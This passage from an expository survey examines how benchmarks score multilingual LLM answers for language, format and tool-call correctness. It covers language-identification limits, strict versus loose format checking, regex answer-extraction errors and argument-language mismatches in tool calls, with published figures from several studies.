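A stricter script check makes the opposite mistake of rejecting acceptable text. The detector in *TLPO* (2026), a study of how to train models out of language confusion, fails a word if even one of its characters comes from outside the target language. Applied literally, this rule would reject the name "Zoom" in a Korean answer.

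Closely related languages are harder still to tell apart, because they share much of their vocabulary as well as their script. Meister and colleagues tested identifiers on 14 national varieties, including Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. FastText scored 0 on Bosnian, Croatian and Montenegrin. Training data for these three were scarce and there were only 16, 16 and 4 test texts, so the zeros are weak evidence of how often a better-trained version would fail. But UniLID, which did much better on them, still averaged only 0.72 over the 14 varieties. A benchmark that required answers in Croatian and relied on such a tool would sometimes record correct answers as failures. MTM-Bench avoids the problem by using three languages that are easy to tell apart, but its rule would need much longer word lists to cover Croatian and Serbian.

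### Names, loanwords and deliberate mixing

Foreign words aren't always errors. Marchisio and colleagues point out that Japanese writers often use English acronyms such as AI. The researchers removed capitalised words from their English dictionary to avoid counting names and acronyms as mistakes, and they left out many questions about American parks, presidents and brands for a similar reason. An allowlist solves the problem more directly, but only for names that its makers anticipated. Anticipating names is manageable in MTM-Bench, whose makers wrote every item, but much harder with real users' questions.

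The right rule depends on the purpose of the answer. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical answers in several languages, instructs human raters to accept terms such as MRI and DNA where speakers of the language normally use them, and to accept an English term in brackets after the local one, as in 多发性硬化症(multiple sclerosis). Raters count mixed language as a fault if it hinders understanding or leaves text untranslated that should have been in the target language. Under MTM-Bench's strict rule, a Chinese answer containing the words "multiple sclerosis" would fail unless they were on the allowlist, even though the English name may well help a patient look up the disease. HealMed's rule is closer to what readers need, but a program can't easily apply it because someone has to judge whether the mixture hinders understanding.

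Many bilingual people mix languages on purpose, and they may want a model to do the same. Zhan and colleagues' criterion applies to tasks that explicitly ask for an answer in one language, and they say it isn't meant to judge mixing that users permit or prefer. *OLA* (2026) covers the harder case in which the user's own message mixes two languages, such as Korean and English, and the model has to infer which one to answer in. Some errors are clear even then. The study found answers that switched halfway into languages the user had not used, and Korean answers in which a word changed script partway through but kept its pronunciation. A check on an answer's dominant language could miss both.

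### How much the strict rule costs Spanish

To see how much their results depended on how strict the scoring was, Zhan and colleagues rescored 1,800 existing answers under a relaxed rule that tolerates a limited number of foreign words. The answers came from all 20 models and all 30 language purity items, with the instruction and source text in English, and included 600 for each of the three response languages.

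| Response language | Joint success, strict | Joint success, relaxed | Answers that changed to a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0 |
| Spanish | 0.550 | 0.637 | 52 |
| Chinese | 0.525 | 0.527 | 1 |

Spanish answers succeed less often than English ones, by 35.3 percentage points under the strict rule and 26.7 points under the relaxed rule. The strict treatment of leftover words therefore explains about a quarter of the strict-rule gap in this sample. The 52 answers had the right meaning and format, and failed the strict rule only because of words that the relaxed rule accepts. Across the language purity tasks, the typical leftover words in Spanish answers were "Room", "Building" and "Hall".

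A more lenient language rule hardly changes the Chinese penalty, because Chinese answers in this task family fail mainly by getting the update wrong or leaving part of it out.

The choice of rule also changes the gap between Spanish and Chinese, which is 2.5 points under the strict rule and 11 points under the relaxed one. In the full benchmark, joint success is almost equal, at 71.1% for Spanish and 70.6% for Chinese. A relaxed rule might separate them there too, but the rescoring covered less than 4% of all answers and only one task family, so it can't show by how much.

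Whether the relaxed rule is fairer depends on what Spanish speakers would accept. An office worker in Miami might find "Room 327" normal in a Spanish message, particularly if the sign on the door is in English. The human audit can't settle this, because the auditors resolved disagreements using the same list of edge cases that defines the rule, and again no native Spanish speaker took part. For answers selected for close review, they agreed with 99.4% of the language verdicts on English responses, 98.8% on Spanish ones and 98.0% on Chinese ones, much higher than their agreement on meaning in Spanish and Chinese. This is good evidence that the program applies the rule as intended, but it doesn't show that readers would accept the same answers.

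### The right language and good language

An answer can be entirely in the right language and still be badly written. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the example "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen", Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand". The last word has the wrong ending and should be "Thaimaahan". Any reasonable language identifier would label the sentence as Finnish, and its meaning is clear. Under MTM-Bench's scoring, it could pass on meaning, language and format.

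Adding a grammar score would require a reliable way to find grammar errors. Burkert and colleagues tested whether language models can find them. Professional linguists wrote the test sentences, 100 in each of 30 languages, half of them correct and half with an error. The researchers accepted a sentence only if it had already misled at least two of five models. They then asked 53 models whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

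The researchers scored the replies with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.36, with about 68% of its replies correct, and most models were close to 0. The models more often accepted a faulty sentence than rejected a good one. The scores were low because the researchers chose unusually difficult sentences. On items not selected for difficulty, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

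These results measure how well models recognise errors, not how many they make in their own writing. The two abilities may differ, as grammar and translation did in the same benchmark, where their scores had a correlation of only 0.56 across models. The GPT-5 family, for example, was among the best at translation but did poorly on grammar. An LLM judge could probably catch ordinary grammar mistakes but would miss many subtle ones, so a high grammar score from it would not guarantee good writing.

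### Wrong-language output in recent models

Language models still sometimes reply in the wrong language. In MTM-Bench, the share of answers that pass the language check ranges from 79.1% for LLaMA-3 to 95.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-5.4 at 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 93.0%. The averages by response language are 96.5% for English, 89.0% for Spanish and 86.0% for Chinese. When the instruction, source text and response are all in the same language, 97.5% of answers pass, compared with 86.0% when only the response language differs. Marchisio and colleagues found a similar drop in 2024, but the rates aren't comparable because a single word in the wrong language, such as "Room", is enough to fail an answer in MTM-Bench.

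For less common languages, the first difficulty is knowing whether a model can write them at all. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used 20 prompts to ask models which languages they support and checked the claims with language identification. The check confirmed 134 of the 187 languages that GPT-5.4 named, 140 of the 187 that Claude Opus 4.6 named, and 17 of the 18 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named. An unconfirmed language may be one the model can't write, but identifiers are also least accurate on rare languages, so they may have failed to recognize some that the model can write.

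Language failures can also come from the servers that run a model. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about server faults that had worsened Claude's answers in August and early September. One began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them, such as the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of a reply. In other cases, the fault put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

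Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks and tried the new version on a small group. The company said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" from the three faults. It said one reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

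A test that scores only the final content could easily miss this kind of fault, because an answer with one Thai word in it may still be correct. Identifying the language of the whole answer would probably miss it too, since nearly all the text is English. A script check is well suited to finding it. For languages with the Latin alphabet, the word check in the Language Confusion Benchmark detects characters from other scripts, such as Thai characters in an English answer. But if the fault is rare, a small test set might contain no affected answers. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

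## Checking whether the answer has the required form

Format seems the easiest of the three requirements to check, because a program can count sentences or look for a banned word without interpreting the answer. But the program may apply a rule too literally, and if it looks for the answer in only one place, it can mark a correct answer wrong because it appears somewhere else.

### Five kinds of rule in MTM-Bench

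The format rules that Zhan and colleagues wrote cover five kinds of constraint. The table gives a made-up answer that breaks each one.

| Constraint | Answer that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Yes or no with a brief reason | "The author criticises the professor." (no "yes" or "no") |
| Output only the value | "The final deadline is Friday at 4 PM." |
| Single sentence | "The workshop is in Room 327. It will still take place." |
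| Banned word | "The workshop is not cancelled", if "cancelled" is banned |
| Required opening | "The workshop has moved", if the answer must begin with "Update:" |

An answer fails the output-only check if it adds an introduction or explanation to the value, but small formatting differences that leave the value unchanged are allowed. If the correct deadline is Friday at 4 PM, "Friday, 4 PM" should pass, but "Friday at 4 PM, because the registrar extended it" fails even though the value is correct. A person might welcome the explanation, but it could break a program that copies the answer into a calendar.

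Models often broke such strict rules in final-state extraction, where format correctness averaged 79.6%, compared with 90.6% in semantic reversal and 93.6% in the language purity tasks.

Some of the recorded failures are mistakes by the checker. Among the answers selected for close review, human auditors agreed with 90.8% of the format verdicts on English answers, 91.4% on Spanish ones and 89.0% on Chinese ones. They agreed with at least 98% of the language verdicts in the same sample, so the format check was less reliable than the language check. Strict output-only rules and punctuation were among the common causes of disagreement. For example, "The workshop starts at 4 p.m. in Room 327." is one sentence, but a simple program that counts full stops would find three. It would find none in a Chinese sentence unless it also recognised the Chinese full stop (。).

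### Strict and loose scoring

Many format checkers follow the example of IFEval, a benchmark from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can verify. The 25 kinds of instruction include writing more than 400 words, mentioning a keyword at least three times, using no commas, and putting the whole answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

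One instruction asks the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose a model does this but adds asterisks around the last five words to make them bold. A search for the exact phrase then fails, although most readers would say that the model had obeyed. IFEval therefore reports a *strict* score, which uses the answer as written, and a *loose* score:

Loose verdict = 1 if at least one of eight versions of the answer passes the strict check, otherwise 0

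The program makes the eight versions by combining three changes. It can remove the marks for bold and italic text, the first line (which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."). It can make or skip each change, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

Loose scoring passes some good answers that strict scoring fails, but it also passes some bad ones. For example, a 55-word answer breaks a 50-word limit but passes if loose scoring removes a first line of ten words. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The difference was small for the two models they tested in 2023. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict count and 79.3% by the loose count. For PaLM 2 S, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%.

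However, IFEval's overall score mixes language with form, because one of its 25 kinds of instruction specifies the language of the response. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses strict and loose scoring but gives zero to an answer in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. That is a defensible way to measure whether an answer is useful, but a low score doesn't show whether the model broke a rule on form or wrote in the wrong language.

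IFEval also doesn't check whether the content is right. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, and a short answer with the wrong name would meet that limit. *IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 280 questions about sound recordings, scores form and meaning separately and also counts the answers that pass both. On the 50 or so questions that required a format such as JSON, an audio version of GPT-4o had the right form in 92% of its answers, the right meaning in 70%, and both in 66%. Qwen2-Audio scored 22%, 46% and 8% on the same measures, often failing on form because it omitted the double quotation marks that JSON requires. The test is small and its models are old, but IFEval's method alone would have missed that the GPT-4o model's main weakness was meaning.

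### Errors in the checkers themselves

For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, a human checked 100 automatic verdicts and agreed with 92. In the other eight, the program had failed an answer that the human passed. One of the eight involved a rule on connectives (words such as "however"), where the program's word list lacked some valid forms.

The human reviewer overturned none of the program's 53 passes and eight of its 47 failures, or 17%. The report concludes that its published scores are lower bounds and that corrections would raise most models' strict scores by one or two percentage points. That is probably right, though a sample of 53 passes is too small to rule out a false-pass rate of a few percent.

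*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found several prompts in IFEval that no answer could pass. One required the character "#" at least four times, but the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another told the model to repeat a sentence word for word, commas included, and also to avoid commas. Such prompts are few, and the paper corrects them, but failing one is not evidence that a model follows instructions poorly.

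### The same rule in different words

Even a flawless checker tests only whether an answer obeys a rule, and how often models obey the same rule depends on the instruction's wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, a separate study by several of the MTM-Bench researchers. Their test, WISE, has 100 short tasks that must be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only the wording of the length rule changes between versions of a task. Each model answered each version three times. The table shows average results for 11 models.

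| Wording of the rule | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

When the plain wording asked for five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." With the last wording in the table, it added a sixth word, "here". In a second round of tests, the instruction "Use no word count except N" did even worse, scoring 18.7% against 49.2% for the plain wording.

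Length, word order and phrasing all seem to affect how often models succeed, and the study can't fully separate their effects. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the results well. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" has in effect two negatives, yet models did as well with it as with the plain version. Among purely positive wordings tested on nine models, success fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the number came at the end of the sentence ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N").

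Unclear instructions don't fully explain the problem either. Five people read six of the wordings from the two rounds of tests, and for each wording at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words. All five agreed every time that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, yet models succeeded 12.2 percentage points less often with it than with the plain wording. Five readers is a small sample, but the gap between their understanding and the models' behaviour is large.

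The wording also changes the rankings. Among model pairs with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places under "Use no word count except N". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

The size and even the direction of the effect of "avoid" wording depend on the rule. When the answer had to contain a keyword exactly once, "avoid" wording cut success from 77.4% to 44.3% on average over six models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly. When the answer had to be 8 to 12 words long, success fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%. When the answer had to be valid JSON with given fields and nothing else, "avoid" wording raised success from 13.1% to 20.6%. Most of the JSON failures were outputs that a parser couldn't read, and almost none had the wrong fields.

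The length results cover only English. The counting method treats any text between two spaces as one word, so it would not work in Chinese. The study also left two Gemini models out of its main averages because their saved answers were suspiciously short. The researchers' software may have stored them incorrectly.

Translating an instruction also rewords it, so the problem extends to multilingual tests. In MTM-Bench, format correctness averages 87.5% with English instructions, 89.8% with Spanish and 86.6% with Chinese. These differences are small, and they could reflect the wording of the instructions in each language as much as the models' ability in it.

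### When a format rule hides what a model knows

In MTM-Bench and IFEval, the form of the answer is part of what the user wants. Many other benchmarks require a particular form only to make scoring easier, and then report the result as a measure of knowledge. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, which compares models' performance in English and Bengali, a language with more than 230 million speakers. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate eight English benchmarks of common sense, science, mathematics and general knowledge. They then prompted ten open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to answer both versions in the form "Correct Answer: [option]".

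The study scores every answer in three ways. *Exact match* accepts an answer if it begins with the expected option, after small adjustments such as ignoring capital letters. The *LLM-judge score* is the share of answers that a GPT-based judge considers equivalent to the correct one, whatever their form. The *response error rate* (RER) is the share of answers that do not begin with any valid option, right or wrong:

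RER = (1/n) × Σ 1[rᵢ begins with none of the options in Pᵢ]

Here n is the number of answers, rᵢ is an answer and Pᵢ is the set of valid options for its question. The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Suppose the options are A to D and the right one is B. The answer "C" fails exact match because it is wrong, but it is not a response error because it has the required form. An answer that begins "Let's consider each option" and ends by choosing B is a response error and also fails exact match, even though B is correct.

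The table shows four of the ten models and the average of all ten. Each pair of figures gives English first and Bengali second, and the gap is English minus Bengali.

| Model | RER | Exact match | LLM judge | Gap by exact match | Gap by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.3:70b | 0.048 / 0.015 | 0.851 / 0.752 | 0.845 / 0.745 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| qwen2.5:72b | 0.009 / 0.247 | 0.895 / 0.599 | 0.856 / 0.767 | 0.295 | 0.089 |
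| mistral:7b | 0.733 / 0.721 | 0.170 / 0.112 | 0.627 / 0.328 | 0.058 | 0.299 |
| deepseek-r1:70b | 0.494 / 0.200 | 0.458 / 0.638 | 0.935 / 0.879 | −0.179 | 0.057 |
| Average of ten | 0.150 / 0.173 | 0.700 / 0.520 | 0.794 / 0.625 | 0.180 | 0.169 |

The model deepseek-r1:70b writes out its reasoning before it answers. In English, 49.4% of its answers lacked the required opening, so it scored 0.458 by exact match, the second-lowest of the ten models. The same answers scored 0.935 by the judge, the highest of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the smaller mistral:7b scored 0.048 in English by exact match and 0.678 by the judge, and 91.4% of its answers did not begin with a valid option. An early draft of the study concluded that Mistral models were weak in both languages, but Bhowmik and colleagues withdrew that conclusion when they saw the response error rates.

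### Why unequal format failure biases a comparison

An answer can pass exact match only if it begins with a valid option. For any set of questions, therefore,

Exact match = (1 − RER) × accuracy among answers with a valid opening

For deepseek-r1:70b in English, 1 − RER is 0.506. Dividing the exact-match score of 0.458 by 0.506 gives an accuracy of about 0.91 among the well-formed answers. In Bengali, 0.638 divided by 0.800 gives about 0.80. The model was therefore more accurate in English among answers in the required form, but it used that form in only about half of its English answers, compared with four-fifths of its Bengali ones. Exact match is the product of the two rates, so it is 0.179 higher in Bengali, while the judge's score is 0.057 higher in English.

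The imbalance is reversed for qwen2.5:72b, which almost always used the required form in English but failed to in a quarter of its Bengali answers. The same division gives about 0.90 for English and 0.80 for Bengali. The gap of 0.11 is close to the judge's 0.089 and far below the 0.295 under exact match, so most of this model's apparent weakness in Bengali was due to format.

If the response error rate were the same in both languages and the well-formed answers were representative of the rest, exact match would shrink the gap in proportion but could not reverse it. This is roughly what happened with mistral:7b, which broke the format in over 70% of its answers in each language. Its gap was 0.299 by the judge's count and 0.058 by exact match. The gap reverses when the language with the higher accuracy also has a higher response error rate and loses enough additional answers to fall behind.

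Unequal rates of format failure therefore bias comparisons between languages. Random scoring errors tend to average out as a test gets longer, but if a model keeps breaking the format more often in one language, adding questions makes the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it.

Averaging over models can hide the problem. The average gap is 0.180 by exact match and 0.169 by the judge, but these figures are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For the five models with a response error rate above 10% in either language, the two estimates of the gap differ by 0.09 to 0.24. For the three models below 5% in both languages, they differ by less than 0.05.

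Dividing by 1 − RER is only a rough correction, because the published figures are averages over nine sets of questions and a model may use the required form more often on easy questions. For the smaller deepseek-r1:14b, the correction gives a gap of about 0.22, close to the 0.236 from exact match but well above the 0.141 from the judge.

The judge has faults too. It is meant to ignore form, but it probably penalised short answers on the English version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best continuation of a text. Seven models scored between 0.583 and 0.905 by exact match but 0.352 to 0.423 by the judge. Format can't explain the gap, since five of the seven made almost no response errors. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge compared a bare option label with the full text of the correct continuation and rejected the label as too different. The two DeepSeek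 models, which restate the continuation in full, scored 0.898 and 0.933 by the judge.

The main effects remain when HellaSwag is left out. The gap for qwen2.5:72b is then 0.247 by exact match and 0.116 by the judge, and the reversal for deepseek-r1:70b persists. But the average gap falls to 0.163 by exact match and rises to 0.192 by the judge, so which method finds the larger average gap depends on whether HellaSwag is included.

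The study used a single judge and did not compare its verdicts with human ones, so it can't show whether the judge is equally strict in both languages. It also did not check the translated questions one by one. A bad translation would lower a model's Bengali score under both methods, so it can't easily explain why the methods disagree about the same answers, but it may make the remaining gap of about 0.17 larger than the true difference in ability. The format instruction was also in Bengali, and the WISE results suggest that a different phrasing might have produced fewer response errors. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how current systems perform, but the arithmetic applies to any model that breaks a format more often in one language than in another.

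### Finding the answer in the text

Many benchmarks let the model reason before it answers, then search its text for the final answer with a *regular expression* (regex), a pattern such as "Final answer:" followed by anything. This is fairer to reasoning models, but the search can fail, and so can the later comparison with the correct answer.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran into both problems on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324 hard questions, and each answer had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old scorer extracted no answer from "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", where \boxed is a common command for marking a result. When it did extract an answer, it did not count 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal, although they differ only by rounding.

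In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face reported rescoring all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a more flexible program, Math-Verify. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in \boxed. The mathematics top 20 changed greatly, but the overall top four stayed the same.

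A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer, or because it finds the answer but fails to recognise it as correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), which covers 36 open models and 15 benchmarks, separates these two losses. It compares regex scoring with verdicts from a large language model that agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points three models lost under regex scoring.

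| Model and task | Total loss | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

A measure like the response error rate would reveal Llama's problem but not the other two. Gemma followed the format but then gave a longer answer than the reference, which lowered its score in the comparison. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European model, describes a similar distortion on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B under regex scoring but lost to it according to both an LLM judge and human raters. The paper argues that small differences such as bold type should count only in tests of formatting.

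An LLM judge avoids many of these errors but is expensive to run on millions of answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 210 million parameters, to compare answers with reference answers. It scored 98.5% of MMLU answers correctly, compared with 88.1% for regex scoring.

In the studies so far, scorers rejected correct answers, which is how programs that compare answers by fixed rules usually err. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Small settings matter a great deal, as four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's errors on answers it should have handled. *TinyV* (2025) analysed wrongly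 rejected answers and found that language differences were the largest source of errors, ahead of formatting and notation. MTM-Bench's checker for final-state extraction reduces this risk because it accepts values written in another language.

Scorers can also give credit for answers that the model never gave. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight benchmarks for models that read images as well as text. One of them, MMAD, has questions about industrial parts, such as whether a part is defective. If its scoring code can't find an option letter in the model's answer, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to that answer. A model that replied "The object is a nail" got credit for answering "Yes".

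The researchers had people read 110 answers, from two models, in which the code had found no option letter. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the code, which guesses in such cases, marked 72% as correct. Over the whole benchmark, Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.741 with this guessing and 0.522 when such answers were counted as wrong. Counting them all as wrong is also inaccurate, because it rejects correct answers given in words, such as "No".

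In ScienceQA, another of the eight, a small difference in format can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Its code looks for "The answer is B.", but the Llama model usually wrote "The answer is (B)." When the pattern didn't match, the code chose an option at random. Rescoring the same answers, with both forms accepted and anything still unreadable counted as wrong, raised the model's score from 0.448 to 0.743.

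These models are fairly small and compressed to run on one consumer graphics card. On MMAD, the choice of rule did not change the scores of the three models that always gave a clear letter. But *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found similar extremes on other benchmarks. One model scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did. Another produced two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. It scored 100% if the scorer ignored the unreadable answers and 0.2% if the scorer counted them as wrong.

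Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish the share of answers the scorer could not read, along with the score under at least two rules. A low share is not enough by itself, because a scorer can find a letter in every answer and still pick the wrong one. The reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave a readable letter every time on MMAD, but it often repeated the list of options before choosing one. Some versions of the benchmark's code keep the first letter they find and others keep the last. The same answers scored 0.689 with the first letter and 0.784 with the last. The last letter matched the model's stated choice in every case the researchers checked.

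## Tool calls with the right function and arguments in the wrong language

Developers often give a language model *tools*, functions in other software that can look up an order, book a flight or check the weather. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text, and another program reads it and runs the function. That program often can't work out what a slightly wrong call means, even when a person could.

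Suppose a Spanish speaker tells a food-ordering assistant "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"). In an example from Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, the correct call is

`add_item(item="pan sin gluten")`

Here `add_item` is the function name, `item` is an argument name and "pan sin gluten" is the argument value. The developer chose the two names, which stay the same whatever language the customer speaks, but the value comes from the customer's request. The model in the example wrote `item="gluten-free bread"`, which is the right product in the wrong language. Chauhan and colleagues call this *argument language mismatch*. If the shop lists its products in Spanish, a search for the English phrase may find nothing.

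In the workshop notice, language and format were separate, since a Chinese answer could have one sentence or two. In a tool call, the same few characters often determine both, because the program may accept only one exact string in one language. If the value doesn't match, the program reports an error or an empty result, whether the value was in the wrong language, misspelled or the wrong product.

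Scorers that give one verdict per call have the same limitation. For *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) translated the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used English benchmark, into Arabic. Their scorer compares the function, structure and values of each call with a reference and gives a single verdict. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on average when requests were in Arabic, whichever language the tool descriptions used. The verdict doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstood the Arabic from one that understood it but wrote the values in the wrong language.

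Scoring the choice of function separately from the argument values helps locate errors in tool calls. Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, trained Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, on either English or Arabic tool calls. On Arabic versions of two standard test sets, both versions of the model chose the right function at least 97% of the time. The share of calls that also had every argument value right was 69% after English training and 78% after Arabic training on one set, and 61% and 75% on the other. The difference therefore lies in the values, though a value can be wrong in language, meaning or both.

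### Five stages of a call

Chauhan and colleagues translated the Berkeley benchmark into Spanish and other languages. They scored each *turn*, meaning one user message and the calls it requires, in five stages, including a separate one for language. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, on Spanish requests before any further training.

| Stage | Published rate | Turns that pass | Pass rate among turns that passed the stage before |
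|---|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly whether to call a tool | 99.6% | 234 | 99.6% |
| Chooses the right function | 91.5% | 215 | 91.9% |
| Supplies all required argument names | 91.5% | 215 | 100% |
| Writes the values in the right language | 52.3% | 123 | 57.2% |
| Matches the whole reference call | 32.3% | 76 | 61.8% |

The paper publishes only percentages, and these are cumulative, so each is a share of all 235 turns. All five correspond to whole numbers of turns out of 235, and an appendix defines the turns that pass each stage as a subset of those that passed the previous one. Dividing each count by the one above it gives the conditional rates in the last column. The main text describes each metric as conditional on success at the earlier stages, which could suggest that 52.3% is the share of turns with the right argument names that also had the right language. If that were so, the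 rates would have to be multiplied together, and only about 14% of turns would pass all five stages.

The final score of 32.3% would not reveal where the calls fail. A model that chose the wrong function two-thirds of the time and did everything else perfectly would score about the same, and its developer might try to write clearer tool descriptions. For Qwen2.5-14B, that would address only a small part of the problem. Of the 159 turns that failed, 1 failed at the decision to call, 19 at the choice of function, 92 at the language of the values and 47 at the final match. Language therefore accounts for 58% of the failures:

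Language share = (argument-name rate − language rate) ÷ (100 − full-match rate) = (91.5 − 52.3) ÷ (100 − 32.3)

The paper gives 29.6% because its formula subtracts the full-match rate from the language rate, which wrongly counts the 47 turns whose language was right as language failures. The paper also calls language the dominant remaining failure after reinforcement learning, because its formula shows the language share rising to 47%, but the share falls to 36% by the formula above.

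The stages still don't separate meaning from language completely. If the customer asked for gluten-free bread, `item="gluten-free bread"` and `item="white bread"` would both stop at the language stage, although only the first names the right product. MTM-Bench avoids this by scoring meaning regardless of language. The language check can also be more lenient than its definition, which requires every text value to be in the user's language. An LLM judge gives each value 2 points for the right language, 1.5 for a partial match and 1 for the wrong language, and the turn passes if the average is at least 1.8. A turn with five values could therefore pass with one in English.

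The reference answers aren't entirely consistent. The translation instructions say to keep city names in English, but one of the paper's examples marks `destination="Paris"` as a mismatch and "París" as correct. Some of the recorded mismatches, particularly in names, may therefore be debatable.

### A test set chosen for its failures

Chauhan and colleagues measured the 52.3% on 832 selected turns, about 16% of the dataset. They included a turn if at least one of its values had been translated out of English, or if a baseline model had produced a language mismatch on it. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model uses the right language in ordinary Spanish requests. Many of the excluded turns presumably contain only numbers, fixed codes or names, with nothing to translate. The second criterion also makes the baseline look worse, because it adds turns on which a baseline had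 already failed.

Language mismatches caused 39% of the turns in this test set to fail, and 49% in a second set with less familiar functions. If the same model served as the baseline for selecting the turns, it had no recorded mismatches outside the 832 selected, so its rate over the whole dataset would be roughly 6% to 8%. That would still be a serious fault in a system that takes orders, but it is far below the rates for the selected turns.

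In the second test set, the language was right for 92.3% of values chosen from a fixed list, 61.7% of names and 48.5% of free text. An assistant that mostly selects from menus would therefore use the wrong language much less often than one that writes search phrases or messages.

### When the program expects English

Many companies serve customers in several languages through software that accepts only English values, so a model makes a mistake if it copies a customer's non-English words into a tool call. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, tested this by translating requests from the Berkeley benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language, while leaving the tools and reference values in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the resulting error rates in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*.

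| Model | English | Chinese | Rise from English to Chinese (points) | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 41.0 | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 39.5 | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 36.5 | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 33.5 | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 | 25.5% | 20.0% |

These rates include every kind of error, but Luo and colleagues found that language mismatch was the main reason for the increase. When they translated the requests but left the words needed as argument values in English, errors fell substantially. Some models did as well as they had with fully English requests, or better, so they could evidently understand the Chinese or Hindi around those words.

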